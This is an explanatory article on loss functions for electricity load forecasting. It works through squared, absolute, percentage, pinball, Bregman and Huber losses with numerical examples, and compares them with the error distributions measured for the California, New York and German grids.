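# Loss functions for electricity load forecasting: squared error, skewed errors and asymmetric alternatives

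## Load forecasts, forecast errors and loss functions

Electricity load forecasting predicts how much electricity consumers will draw at a future time. This amount, the load, can be that of a household, a substation serving a neighbourhood or a whole grid, and larger loads are usually measured in megawatts (MW). Most forecasts come from statistical or machine-learning models, whose builders decide how to penalise errors by choosing a loss function. This function turns a forecast and the load that followed into a penalty, and training makes the average penalty as small as possible. The usual choice is mean squared error, which penalises a forecast 100 MW too low as much as one 100 MW too high. Real errors often fall unevenly on the two sides, and forecasting too low can have quite different consequences from forecasting too high, so researchers have proposed various other losses.

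### From one household to a whole grid

Short-term forecasting covers the next few hours to several days. *Short-Term Electricity-Load Forecasting by Deep Learning* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 650 papers. It describes the task as finding a function that predicts the load some hours ahead from recent loads and outside variables, such as weather and the calendar.

Load is harder to forecast for a single home than for many homes together. One home's load jumps whenever someone turns on an oven or an electric shower, and two similar houses can have very different load curves on the same Monday. A low-voltage feeder, the cable that runs from a neighbourhood substation along the street, supplies about 40 homes, and their combined load is smoother. The combined load of 500 homes follows much the same pattern from day to day. Forecasts for homes and feeders help people schedule batteries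 and car charging and keep cables within their limits, while forecasts for a whole grid help them decide which power stations to run.

### A day-ahead forecast in use

Storing large amounts of electricity is still expensive, so generation has to match load at every instant. Because many power stations cannot start at short notice, the grid operator has to begin scheduling generation the day before.

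The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs most of the state's grid. Its *Day Ahead Summer Report* (2026) of 1 June gives a demand forecast of 31,983 MW for hour 20, which ends at 8 p.m. CAISO expected wind and solar to supply 5,624 MW of this, leaving 26,359 MW for other sources.

Operators first use the load forecast for unit commitment, which means deciding which generating units will be on in each hour. Hodge, Lew and Milligan (2013), in *Short-Term Load Forecasting Error Distributions and Implications for Renewable Integration Studies*, explain that operators often make this decision a day ahead because some thermal plants, such as coal and nuclear, take a long time to start up and shut down. Some operators look two days ahead for the slowest units.

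The operator also holds reserve. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff handbook from the US energy regulator, defines operating reserves as capability above firm demand, held to cover changes in demand and equipment failures. In CAISO's report, the hour-20 forecast plus reserve is 33,969 MW, so the reserve is 1,986 MW, or about 6% of the forecast. Not all of that is available to cover a forecast error, since a power station may fail in the same hour. Operators can also adjust the forecast. CAISO's *Day-Ahead System Summary* for 2 August 2025 lists an adjustment of 2,749 MW to a forecast of 33,235 MW for hour 19.

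Dispatch takes place on the day itself and sets how much each running unit produces. Operators call on the cheapest units first unless reliability requires something else. They schedule output by the hour and then adjust it within the hour, partly through automatic controls. Dispatch can use more recent forecasts than unit commitment can. Hong and Lee (2026), in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*, match forecasts one hour ahead to real-time dispatch and forecasts 12 to 24 hours ahead to the day-ahead market. They put unit commitment at four to six hours ahead, later than Hodge and colleagues do. Only units that start reasonably fast can be committed that late.

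Someone has to buy or sell any difference between the day-ahead schedule and the actual load as balancing power. California's real-time market clears every five minutes. Ferris (2026) notes in *Markets and Pricing* that New England's does too, and that it handles a much smaller volume than the day-ahead market. If a retailer buys 1,000 MW for an hour the day before and its customers then draw 1,050 MW, it pays the real-time price for the additional 50 MW.

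### What happens when the forecast is wrong

If the load in hour 20 is 1,000 MW above the forecast, the operator has committed too few slow, cheap units and cannot start more in time. Units already running raise their output where they can. The operator then uses reserve and gas turbines that start quickly but burn more fuel per unit of electricity. Hodge and colleagues say the main economic effect of under-forecasting is that these expensive fast units replace cheaper baseload plant. Hong and Lee also mention emergency purchases on the spot market and, in extreme cases, rolling blackouts.

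When generation falls short of load, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its scheduled value. If it drops far enough, automatic equipment disconnects customers to protect the rest of the system, generators may trip offline, and outages can cascade. A forecast error alone should seldom cause this, because the reserve can cover the shortfall. The error matters more when it has already used up part of the reserve and a large plant fails in the same hour.

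If the load comes in 1,000 MW below the forecast, too many units are running. The operator turns some down, pays for unneeded fuel and start-ups, and may have to curtail wind or solar power that would have cost almost nothing. A retailer with surplus power sells it back at the real-time price, perhaps at a loss. Frequency rises if nobody corrects the surplus, and a large enough rise can also trip generators, but operators usually have more ways to reduce output than to increase it. Hong and Lee judge that over-forecasting wastes money and rarely threatens stability.

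Forecasting too high and forecasting too low therefore have different kinds of consequences. The difference in cost depends on the grid, the hour and the market, and can be found only by measuring it.

### Training and the loss function

A forecasting model has parameters, numbers that fix how it turns inputs into a forecast. In a very simple model they might be a base load and an extra amount per degree of temperature; a neural network can have millions. Write y for the actual load, ŷ for the forecast, x for the inputs and θ for the parameters, so that ŷ = f(x; θ). Given n past hours with known loads, training looks for the θ that minimises

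average loss = (1/n) Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ)),

where L is the loss function. For neural networks the search goes in small steps. The training program computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the average loss rises fastest, moves the parameters a little the opposite way and repeats. Dong and colleagues list several variants of this procedure, and all of them follow whatever loss the modeller has supplied. If under-forecasts are expensive and the loss takes no account of that, nothing in the procedure will correct for it.

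The loss used to train a model can differ from the measure used to evaluate it. Forecasters often train on squared error and report percentage error, and a model can do well on one and less well on the other.

### The sign of an error

Forecast error here means actual load minus forecast load:

e = y − ŷ.

A positive error is an under-forecast: more load arrived than the forecast allowed for. A negative error is an over-forecast.

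The literature has no settled sign convention for forecast errors. Hodge and colleagues use forecast minus actual, so the negative mean errors in their paper are under-forecasts. Hong and Lee calculate their reserve requirement from actual minus forecast but their bias as forecast minus actual, so a positive bias in their results means schedules that are too high. All error figures below are actual minus forecast, even where the original paper uses the opposite sign. Reversing the sign of the errors also reverses the sign of their mean, median and skewness and swaps the upper and lower tails, but it leaves the spread and the heaviness of the tails unchanged.

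### Three error measures on four hours

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, (1/n) Σ eᵢ². Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the absolute errors, (1/n) Σ |eᵢ|. Mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of the absolute errors after each is expressed as a percentage of the actual load, (100/n) Σ |eᵢ / yᵢ|.

The table applies them to CAISO's forecasts for hours 17 to 20 from the June 2026 report, with invented actual loads.

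| Hour | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Error (MW) | Squared error (MW²) | Absolute error (MW) | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 27,481 | 27,281 | −200 | 40,000 | 200 | 0.73% |
| 18 | 29,782 | 29,882 | +100 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.33% |
| 19 | 31,565 | 31,465 | −100 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.32% |
| 20 | 31,983 | 32,983 | +1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3.03% |
| Average | | | +200 | 265,000 | 350 | 1.10% |

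The MSE is 265,000 MW². Squared megawatts have no everyday meaning, so people often report the square root of the MSE, the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is about 515 MW here. Minimising either one gives the same parameters.

Hour 20 accounts for 94% of the squared error but only 71% of the absolute error, and that difference can change which forecast looks better. Suppose a rival forecast misses by exactly 400 MW in every hour. Its MAE is 400 MW, worse than the original forecast's 350 MW, but its MSE is 160,000, much better than the original's 265,000. The MSE ranking matches the preference of someone who minds one large miss in the evening more than four moderate misses.

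Reversing the sign of all four errors while keeping the forecasts the same leaves MSE and MAE unchanged. MAPE rises slightly, from 1.10% to 1.15%, because the largest error is now divided by a smaller actual load. MAPE therefore treats over- and under-forecasts alike for a given actual load but not for a given forecast. This imbalance comes from the division and is unrelated to the cost of running a grid. The division causes larger problems at household scale. If a home draws 0.1 kW when the forecast was 0.5 kW, the percentage error is 400%, and if it draws nothing, the percentage error is undefined.

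### Point forecasts, probabilistic forecasts and the shape of errors

A point forecast is a single number for the load at a future time, like the 31,983 MW above. A probabilistic forecast covers the range of loads that might occur, as a full probability distribution or as several quantiles. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of outcomes falls. If the 0.9 quantile for hour 20 is 33,400 MW, the load should stay below that figure nine times in ten. Dong and colleagues found far less deep-learning research on probabilistic load forecasts than on point forecasts.

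Quantiles of past errors can also be used, for example, to size reserve. Hong and Lee set every over-forecast to zero and take the 99.5th percentile of the resulting errors. That much extra capacity would have covered the shortfall in all but 0.5% of cases.

A few other statistics describe how errors spread out, and the four errors in the table can illustrate most of them.

- The mean is the ordinary average, here +200 MW. A mean error that stays away from zero over a long period is a bias.
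- The median is the 0.5 quantile, with half the values on each side. Here it is 0, midway between −100 and +100. One large under-forecast has pulled the mean well above it.
- Skewness measures asymmetry. To compute it, take each value's deviation from the mean, cube it, average the cubes and divide by the cube of the standard deviation. It is positive when the longer tail lies on the side of high values, and for these four errors it is about +0.98.
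- Excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. As NIST's *Kurtosis*, a reference page from the US standards institute, sets out, kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation. It equals 3 for a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and excess kurtosis subtracts that 3.

Estimating excess kurtosis takes a lot of data. The kurtosis of any four numbers is at most 7/3, so four errors always appear to have light tails, however extreme one of them is. A year of 8,760 hourly errors is a more reasonable basis, though it still contains only a handful of the rare large errors that matter most.

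Bias and skewness are easy to confuse. An error distribution that is symmetric around +200 MW is biased but not skewed, and adding 200 MW to every forecast removes the bias. A skewed distribution can have a mean of zero if many small over-forecasts offset a few large under-forecasts, and adding a constant to every forecast doesn't change its shape.

### Two meanings of "asymmetric"

Papers on load forecasting use the word "asymmetric" both for errors and for their costs. Past forecasts and loads are enough to show how errors are distributed, including whether they lean to one side and which tail is longer, so no price data are needed. Hodge and colleagues compared the errors from two American grids with the Gaussian curve that many simulation studies assume. The cost of errors depends on power stations, contracts and blackouts. Hong and Lee start from these costs when they object to measures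 that treat over- and under-forecasts alike.

Skewed errors and asymmetric costs can each occur without the other. A grid's forecast might be 500 MW too low as often as it is 500 MW too high. The error distribution is then symmetric, but if a shortfall costs more than a surplus, the operator has good reason to schedule above the middle of the distribution. On another grid, a few heatwaves might produce a long tail of under-forecasts while every megawatt of error costs the same in both directions. That operator has no cost reason to favour high forecasts over low ones, but would be wrong to describe the errors with a bell curve, and doing so would probably lead it to hold too little reserve.

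## What squared error assumes and what it does not

If forecast errors are Gaussian, independent of one another and have the same variance in every hour, minimising mean squared error gives the parameters that make the observed loads most probable. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the possible loads, whatever the shape of their distribution, as long as the variance is finite, so training on squared error does not require Gaussian errors. Errors that are far from Gaussian still make estimates less precise, and intervals based on a standard deviation can be badly wrong.

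### From Gaussian errors to squared error

Suppose that each load is the forecast plus a random error, yᵢ = ŷᵢ + eᵢ, where ŷᵢ = f(xᵢ; θ). Suppose also that the error in hour i has a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σᵢ. The probability density of the load in that hour is then

p(yᵢ | xᵢ) = (1 / √(2πσᵢ²)) exp(−(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)).

The likelihood is the density that the model gives to all n observed loads together, and maximum likelihood estimation chooses the θ that makes it largest. If the errors are independent, the likelihood is the product of the hourly densities:

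likelihood = p(y₁ | x₁) × p(y₂ | x₂) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ).

Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the θ that made the likelihood largest now makes this sum smallest:

negative log-likelihood = Σ [½ log(2πσᵢ²) + (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²)].

Each squared error still has its own divisor here, so a miss counts for less in an hour when load is hard to predict. If the standard deviation has the same value σ in every hour, the divisor comes out of the sum:

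negative log-likelihood = (n/2) log(2πσ²) + (n / (2σ²)) × MSE.

The parameters θ affect only the MSE, so the same θ minimises both sides whatever the value of σ. Minimising over σ² as well gives σ² = MSE, which is why people often read the RMSE as the standard deviation of the errors. Cataldo (2026) sets out the same result in *Halo* for neural networks that forecast time series.

Errors in load forecasts are probably not independent. If a forecast is too low at 5 p.m. because the day is hotter than expected, it will probably be too low at 6 p.m. as well. *Deep Time-Series Forecasting in 10 Years* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) considers models that forecast many steps at once. When the errors are correlated, the Gaussian likelihood contains eᵀΣ⁻¹e instead of the sum of squares, where e is the list of errors and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each error varies and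 how each pair varies together.

If the errors in two hours each have a standard deviation of 500 MW and their correlation is 0.8, a loss that accounts for the correlation gives a penalty of 1.1 to errors of +500 and +500 MW. It gives a penalty of 10 to errors of +500 and −500 MW, because errors of opposite sign are much rarer. Squared error penalises both pairs equally. Correlations of this kind are common in other series too. *DistDF* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that just over half of the correlations between forecast steps in a road-traffic data set exceeded 0.1, even given the recent history.

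Both papers call the gap between the two losses a "bias" of MSE, meaning a difference between two penalties, not between forecasts and loads. Both penalties have their lowest expected value when the forecast for each hour is that hour's mean, so ignoring the correlation doesn't by itself push forecasts up or down. It does use the data less efficiently, and it can change how a model trades off errors across hours when it cannot match every hourly mean.

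### The density that matches a loss

The same steps work for other losses. Grillo, Han and Werpachowska (2022), in *Prediction interval for neural network models using weighted asymmetric loss functions*, give the general rule: minimising a loss l(e) is maximum likelihood estimation for independent errors whose density is proportional to exp(−l(e)). To see why, write the density as

p(e) = exp(−l(e)) / C,

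where C is the area under exp(−l(e)), so that the total probability is 1. Then −log p(e) = l(e) + log C, and log C does not depend on θ. Summing over the hours gives the total loss plus a constant.

For absolute error, l(e) = |e| / b, and the matching density is the Laplace density,

p(e) = (1 / (2b)) exp(−|e| / b).

The Laplace density has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides, at a rate set by the scale b. Its negative log-likelihood is n log(2b) + (n/b) × MAE, so when b is constant, the θ that minimises MAE also maximises the likelihood. Pierre-Simon Laplace arrived at this density in 1774. Scricciolo (2019) recounts in *On asymptotically efficient maximum likelihood estimation of linear functionals* that Laplace obtained it as the distribution for which the sample median is the most likely value of the centre.

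The two densities differ most in their tails. Under a Gaussian distribution, an error of more than four standard deviations in either direction occurs about once every 16,000 hours, or roughly once every two years. Under a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation, it occurs about once every 290 hours, or about 30 times a year.

A loss that levels off for large errors has no matching density, because exp(−l(e)) does not approach zero and the area C under it is infinite. Such a loss can still be a sensible way to penalise forecasts, which suggests that a loss can have a meaning without corresponding to a likelihood.

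### The mean is optimal for any distribution with finite variance

Cataldo concludes that choosing a loss ultimately means choosing an assumed distribution for the outcome, which is true if the aim is maximum likelihood estimation. That does not imply that squared error is useless or wrong when the errors are not normal. Grillo and colleagues draw this distinction for absolute error. Treating it as a likelihood requires Laplace errors, but the forecast that minimises it is the median under any distribution.

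The corresponding result for squared error has a short proof. Fix the inputs x, let Y be the uncertain load given those inputs, and let m be its mean. For any forecast a,

E[(Y − a)²] = E[((Y − m) + (m − a))²]

= E[(Y − m)²] + 2(m − a) E[Y − m] + (m − a)².

The middle term is zero, because E[Y − m] = m − m = 0. Therefore

E[(Y − a)²] = variance of Y + (m − a)².

The forecast affects only the last term, which is never negative and equals zero only when a = m, so the mean is the unique best forecast. The proof does not require the distribution to be Gaussian, symmetric or even continuous. Averaging over all inputs shows that the conditional mean E[Y | x] has the smallest expected squared error of all functions of x, a result that Ding (2024) states as a theorem in *Linear Model and Extensions*. The remaining error is the average conditional variance.

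Squared error picks out the mean only if the variance is finite. If the variance is infinite, every forecast has an infinite expected squared error, as Gneiting (2009) notes in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*. Electricity load has finite variance because it cannot exceed what the network can physically deliver.

A trained model may still miss the conditional mean because it is too rigid or has too little data. For example, load often rises on both hot and cold days, and a straight line in temperature cannot fit that pattern. Ding shows that minimizing squared error then gives the best linear approximation to the conditional mean. If the line has an intercept, its errors also average zero over the population it was fitted to. But it will still be too low on very hot and very cold days and too high on mild ones, and a different loss would still produce a straight line.

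Minimising squared error also constrains only the mean of the forecast, not the rest of the distribution. Suppose a factory draws 120 MW when a production line runs and 80 MW when it doesn't, with equal probability. The forecast that minimises squared error is 100 MW, a load that never occurs. *Lossless Compression* (2025) also derives the mean as the optimum, and notes that a model can do perfectly on MSE with a single-peaked Gaussian forecast when the true distribution has two peaks.

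### Five loads and three forecasts

Suppose the load in an hour is equally likely to be 90, 95, 100, 105 or 160 MW. The mean is 110 MW and the median is 100 MW. The 0.75 quantile is 105 MW, because the load is at or below 105 MW with probability 0.8 but at or below 100 MW with probability only 0.6.

The table shows the expected loss of each forecast. The last column uses a pinball loss of 0.75 per megawatt of under-forecast and 0.25 per megawatt of over-forecast. This expected loss is lowest when the forecast is the 0.75 quantile.

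| Forecast (MW) | Squared error (MW²) | Absolute error (MW) | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 750 | **16** | 10.50 |
| 105 | 675 | 17 | **9.75** |
| 110 | **650** | 20 | 10.00 |

Each forecast is best in one column. The mean is best for estimating totals, because over 1,000 such hours the consumers will use about 110,000 MWh, while the median forecasts add up to only 100,000 MWh. The median, 100 MW, gives the smallest average absolute error. If a megawatt of shortfall costs three times as much as a megawatt of surplus, the cheapest possible forecast is 105 MW.

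The mean exceeds the 0.75 quantile here, so switching from squared error to this pinball loss lowers the forecast, even though the pinball loss penalises under-forecasts more heavily than over-forecasts. A long upper tail can raise the mean above the quantile that minimises the expected pinball loss.

### Which loss targets which quantity

A loss targets a quantity, such as the mean or the median, if forecasting that quantity always gives the lowest expected loss. Gneiting calls such a loss consistent for the quantity. He argues that a request for a forecast should name either the quantity or the loss, because otherwise forecasters may forecast different quantities.

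A simulation in his paper shows how badly this can go wrong. Three forecasters predict a volatile daily asset value over 100,000 days. The "statistician" knows the process that generates the values and forecasts the true conditional mean, the "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist beats the statistician narrowly on absolute error, with 0.96 against 0.97, and by a wide margin on percentage error, because the mean is not the forecast that minimises either of those errors. A forecaster with the same knowledge who gives the median, here about 0.455 times the mean, reduces the absolute error to 0.86.

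Here are the targets of several common losses, with the resulting forecasts for the five loads.

| Loss | Target | Forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 110 |
| Squared error of the logarithm of load | Geometric mean | 107.5 |
| Pinball loss with weights 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 quantile | 105 |
| Squared percentage error | Mean, with each load weighted by 1/y² | 102.2 |
| Absolute error | Median | 100 |
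| Absolute percentage error | Median, with each load weighted by 1/y | 100 |
| A fixed penalty for missing by more than 7.5 MW | Midpoint of the 15 MW interval that most often contains the load | 97.5 |

Hong and Lee describe mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) as the standard metric in load forecasting. MAPE weights each absolute error by 1/y, where y is the actual load. This gives low loads more influence, so the forecast that minimizes expected MAPE is never above the ordinary median. Gneiting warns that MAPE tends to reward severe under-forecasts.

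Minimising mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) favours forecasts below the median, and the effect is larger when the load can vary more widely once the inputs are known. Suppose a home is equally likely to draw 0.2, 0.4, 1, 2 or 3 kW. The mean is 1.32 kW and the median is 1 kW, but the forecast with the lowest MAPE is 0.2 kW, the smallest possible load. For a whole grid the effect almost disappears. If the possible loads follow a lognormal distribution with a spread of 3%, then by Gneiting's formula, the forecast that minimises MAPE is about 0.09% below the median, or 29 MW on a load of 32,000 MW.

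Squared error is not the only loss that targets the mean. Take any convex function φ, meaning one whose graph curves upwards, and define

S(ŷ, y) = φ(y) − φ(ŷ) − φ′(ŷ)(y − ŷ).

This is a Bregman loss. It measures how far the curve at y lies above the tangent drawn at ŷ. If Y has mean m, the expected loss from forecasting ŷ exceeds the expected loss from forecasting m by

φ(m) − φ(ŷ) − φ′(ŷ)(m − ŷ),

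which is never negative, because a convex curve never falls below its tangent. The mean is therefore optimal for every Bregman loss. Leonard Savage proved in 1971 that, under mild smoothness conditions, no other losses have this property. Choosing φ(t) = t² gives squared error.

Savage also showed that squared error is, apart from a constant multiplier, the only Bregman loss that depends on the error alone. So any load-forecasting loss that depends only on e = y − ŷ and penalizes errors of one sign more than the other must target something other than the mean.

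A loss can nonetheless treat the two sides unequally and still target the mean if it also depends on the level of the load. Choosing φ(t) = −log t gives

S(ŷ, y) = y/ŷ − log(y/ŷ) − 1,

which economists call QLIKE. According to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026), financial econometricians regularly use it to evaluate forecasts of variance. If the load is 100 MW, QLIKE gives a forecast of 50 MW a penalty of 0.307 and a forecast of 150 MW a penalty of 0.072. The under-forecast costs over four times as much, yet the best forecast is still the mean, with no safety margin added. A lopsided penalty curve is therefore not enough to show that a loss will raise the forecast.

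QLIKE targets the mean, as squared error does, but it corresponds to a very different distribution. Apart from terms that do not involve the forecast, QLIKE is the negative log-likelihood of an exponential distribution with mean ŷ, whereas squared error corresponds to a normal distribution with constant variance.

*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* describes the family of losses that target a quantile as pinball losses applied after an increasing transformation of both forecast and load. Absolute error on the logarithm of load therefore still targets the median, whereas squared error on the logarithm targets the geometric mean instead of the mean.

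These distinctions matter less when the distribution is symmetric. Gneiting cites a 1969 result by Clive Granger that applies when the density is continuous and symmetric with a single peak. Any loss that penalises positive and negative errors of the same size equally, and is lowest at zero error, is then minimised by forecasting the common mean, median and mode. In that case, the choice between squared and absolute error affects only how precisely a model estimates that centre.

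### Precision without Gaussian errors

A model that targets the right quantity must still estimate it from limited data. The Gauss–Markov theorem gives some support for using squared error to do this, and it does not require Gaussian errors. For a linear model with uncorrelated errors of equal, finite variance, least squares has the lowest variance of all estimators that are unbiased and linear in the observed loads. The median is not linear in the observed loads, so the theorem does not rule out that it could have lower variance.

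Feng, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal convex M-estimation via score matching*, give a formula that compares losses directly. For a linear model whose errors are independent of the inputs, the large-sample variance of the estimated coefficients is proportional to

V = E[l′(e)²] / (E[l″(e)])²,

where l′ and l″ are the first and second derivatives of the loss. No loss can make V smaller than the loss −log p(e), where p is the true error density. Squared error reaches this limit when the errors are Gaussian, so the Gaussian assumption does matter for precision.

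For squared error, V is the variance of the errors. For absolute error it is 1/(4p(0)²), where p(0) is the error density at zero, the median error. With Laplace errors of scale b, these values are 2b² and b², so the sample mean has twice the large-sample variance of the sample median. If the centre of a feeder's load is estimated from 400 independent readings with Laplace errors of scale 10 kW, the standard error is about 0.71 kW for the mean and 0.50 kW for the median. The mean would need 800 readings to match the median's standard error.

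With Gaussian errors, however, the mean is more efficient than the median. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) gives the median's efficiency relative to the mean as 2/π, or about 64%, so using the median is like discarding about 36% of the data and taking the mean of the rest.

In four simulations, Ding compares least squares with least absolute deviations, which is linear regression trained on absolute error. Least squares estimates the slope more precisely when the errors are Gaussian, and least absolute deviations does when they are Laplace or exponential, which is strongly skewed. In these three cases the error distribution is the same at every x, so both methods estimate the same true slope and only the intercept can differ.

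In Ding's fourth simulation, the skewed errors grow with x. The conditional mean then has a slope of 1, while the conditional median has a slope of about 0.69, so comparing the precision of the two estimates means little. Load could behave similarly. If the tail of unexpectedly high loads lengthens as the temperature rises, switching from squared to absolute error will lower the forecasts most on hot days, because the model then forecasts the median instead of the mean, not because it has become more precise.

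Many load data sets are large enough that a factor of two in variance hardly affects the forecast for an ordinary evening. It probably matters more for rare conditions such as a severe heatwave, where a model may have only a few dozen relevant hours, many of them correlated.

### Outliers

The derivative of a loss determines how strongly each observation influences the parameters during training. With squared error, this influence is proportional to the error and has no upper limit. With absolute error, it is the same size for every observation above or below the forecast.

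If a faulty meter records the 160 MW load as 1,600 MW, the mean of the five loads jumps from 110 to 398 MW, while the median stays at 100 MW. Forecasters therefore have to find and remove such readings before training on squared error.

The Huber loss is a compromise between squared and absolute error. It is e²/2 for errors of size up to a threshold K and K|e| − K²/2 beyond it, so an observation's pull on the estimate grows with its error up to K and then stays constant. *Huber means on Riemannian manifolds* (2024) proves that, with Laplace errors, the resulting estimate is more efficient than the ordinary mean for every K. Feng and colleagues consider Cauchy errors, whose tails are so heavy that the variance is infinite. For these errors, the best convex loss closely resembles the Huber loss and achieves at least 87% of the efficiency of maximum likelihood with the true density.

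These results apply to symmetric errors. When the distribution is skewed, the Huber loss also changes what the forecast estimates. With K = 20 MW, its best forecast for the five original loads is 102.5 MW, which lies between the median and the mean. This is better than the mean of 110 MW if the 160 MW reading is a meter fault. But if the reading is a real evening peak that occurs one day in five, the Huber loss reduces the influence of the hours that most concern the grid operator. Someone has to check the data, because the two cases can't be told apart by the size of the error.

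### Intervals from a standard deviation

Forecasters often turn a point forecast into a 90% interval by adding and subtracting 1.645 standard deviations of past errors. That multiplier comes from the Gaussian distribution, so the interval requires the Gaussian assumption even though the point forecast does not. Grillo and colleagues list two established interval methods for neural networks that assume Gaussian errors, the delta method and mean-variance estimation.

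The five loads have a standard deviation of √650 ≈ 25.5 MW, which gives an interval from 68 to 152 MW around the mean. No load falls in the bottom 22 MW of this range. The load should exceed 152 MW 5% of the time but does so 20% of the time. An operator who sized reserve from the upper limit would run short four times as often as planned, even though the point forecast of 110 MW equals the mean.

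Collecting more data does not correct a Gaussian interval for the load in a single hour, because the errors for individual hours stay skewed however large the sample is. A confidence interval for the mean load can still be accurate in large samples, since an average of many errors is approximately Gaussian even when the individual errors are not.

Forecasting quantiles directly avoids assuming that demand is Gaussian. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) does this for electricity demand, training on pinball losses at several quantile levels.

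## How the errors of real load forecasts are distributed

Forecast errors for large grids usually have heavier tails than a Gaussian distribution, and their average is seldom zero. Their skewness is less consistent. In 2010, day-ahead errors in both California and New York had a longer tail on the over-forecast side, while in Germany the side with the longer tail has changed from year to year. Errors for single homes more often have a long tail of under-forecasts, because a home's load can jump far above its usual level but can't fall below zero.

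### California and New York in 2010

Hodge and colleagues compared the day-ahead forecasts of the California and New York grid operators with the actual load in every hour of 2010. For California they also examined forecasts made two days ahead. The average load was 26,186 MW in California and 18,664 MW in New York. The signs below are the reverse of those in their paper.

| Forecast | Mean error (MW) | Standard deviation (MW) | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
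|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, day ahead | +84.71 | 851.05 | −0.44 | 0.92 |
| California, two days ahead | +181.63 | 879.52 | −0.03 | 1.46 |
| New York, day ahead | +447.26 | 665.21 | −0.38 | 3.80 |

All three mean errors are positive, so both operators forecast too little load on average. The day-ahead bias was 0.3% of the average load in California and 2.4% in New York. In New York, the square of the mean error made up 31% of the mean squared error. Adding the mean error of 447 MW to every forecast would have removed that part without changing the loss function. In California, adding that state's mean error to every forecast would have reduced the mean squared error by only 1%.

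The average error was an under-forecast, but the negative skewness means that the longer tail is among the over-forecasts. California's largest day-ahead over-forecast was 4,163 MW and its largest under-forecast was 3,838 MW. Someone who chose a loss function from the average error alone might wrongly put the long tail among the under-forecasts.

Both extremes are much larger than would be expected under a Gaussian distribution. With California's mean and standard deviation, a Gaussian would produce an under-forecast of that size about once in 22 years and an over-forecast of that size about once in 380 years. New York's errors have an excess kurtosis of 3.80, above even the Laplace distribution's 3, because its forecasts were very accurate in many hours and badly wrong in a few. A hyperbolic distribution fitted the errors from both grids better than a Gaussian, and the negative logarithm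 of its density could serve as a loss.

The two California rows describe the same grid in the same year, yet the skewness almost vanishes two days ahead. The largest error at that horizon is an under-forecast of 4,972 MW, compared with a largest over-forecast of 3,380 MW, whereas in the other row the largest error is an over-forecast. Skewness therefore depends on the forecast as well as on the grid, and an estimate from one horizon may not hold for another.

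Hodge and colleagues also averaged the errors by hour and month. California's forecasts tended to be too low during the morning rise in load, especially in summer, and in the early evening in winter. They tended to be too high late on summer nights. New York's were also too low in the morning, most of all in March. Much of the bias can therefore be predicted from the hour and month.

### Later measurements from large grids

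*Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (Möbius, Watermeyer and colleagues, 2023) gives error statistics for Germany and Luxembourg from 2016 to 2019. Their signs need no conversion. The last two columns here are differences between the paper's published quantiles, and they would be equal if the distribution were symmetric.

| Year | Mean error (MW) | Median error (MW) | From 5% quantile to median (MW) | From median to 95% quantile (MW) |
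|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,555 | 1,468 | 3,152 | 3,426 |
| 2017 | 447 | 480 | 2,893 | 2,620 |
| 2018 | 299 | 396 | 3,576 | 3,249 |
| 2019 | 1,223 | 1,196 | 3,462 | 3,616 |
| All four | 881 | 893 | 3,370 | 3,402 |

The forecasts were too low on average in every year. Apart from that bias, the middle 90% of the errors was almost symmetric over the four years together, and its upper and lower sides differed in length by only 1%. The asymmetry was larger in single years, but the upper side was longer in 2016 and 2019 and the lower side in 2017 and 2018. A skewed loss tuned to the 2016 errors would therefore have been skewed in the wrong direction for the next two years.

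The far tails are harder to judge. The largest over-forecast in 2018 was 20,358 MW, nearly nine standard deviations from that year's mean. That hour adds about 0.69 to the year's kurtosis and lowers its skewness by about 0.08. It may be a fault in the data, since the published series had 1,105 missing forecasts, which Möbius and colleagues filled with the average of the weeks before and after. Anyone who fits a distribution to errors like these should first check the extreme hours individually.

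Other forecasts also show heavy tails. In *Neural Network-based Load Forecasting and Error Implication for Short-term Horizon*, Khuntia, Rueda and van der Meijden (2016) trained a small neural network on four years of data from a US grid operator and forecast the load for 2014. The mean error was −62 MW, a slight over-forecast. The histogram had a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and a logistic distribution fitted better. The tails looked heavy even though the researchers had excluded a few misses that reached +10% and −20%. They also used historical weather instead of weather forecasts, so errors in live use would probably have been larger.

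Load forecast errors are not always clearly skewed. For a utility in Maine, *Efficient and Robust Equilibrium Strategies of Utilities in Day-ahead Market* (2019) reports a mean error of 0.07 MWh, a standard deviation of 38.7 MWh, and a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test result consistent with symmetry. Such a test can check symmetry by comparing the errors with the same errors with their signs reversed. It is not very sensitive to differences in the tails, so the test could miss a few large errors on one side.

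Errors can also look normal. *Prediction of the Conditional Probability Densities of Time Interval Extrema* (Yu and Tang, 2025) studies daily peak load in PJM, the grid that serves 65 million people in the eastern and midwestern US. Its model uses PJM's own hourly forecast, temperature and calendar information to predict a distribution for each day's peak. For 2022 and 2023, the differences between the mean of that distribution and the actual peak looked roughly normal in both a histogram and a quantile-quantile plot.

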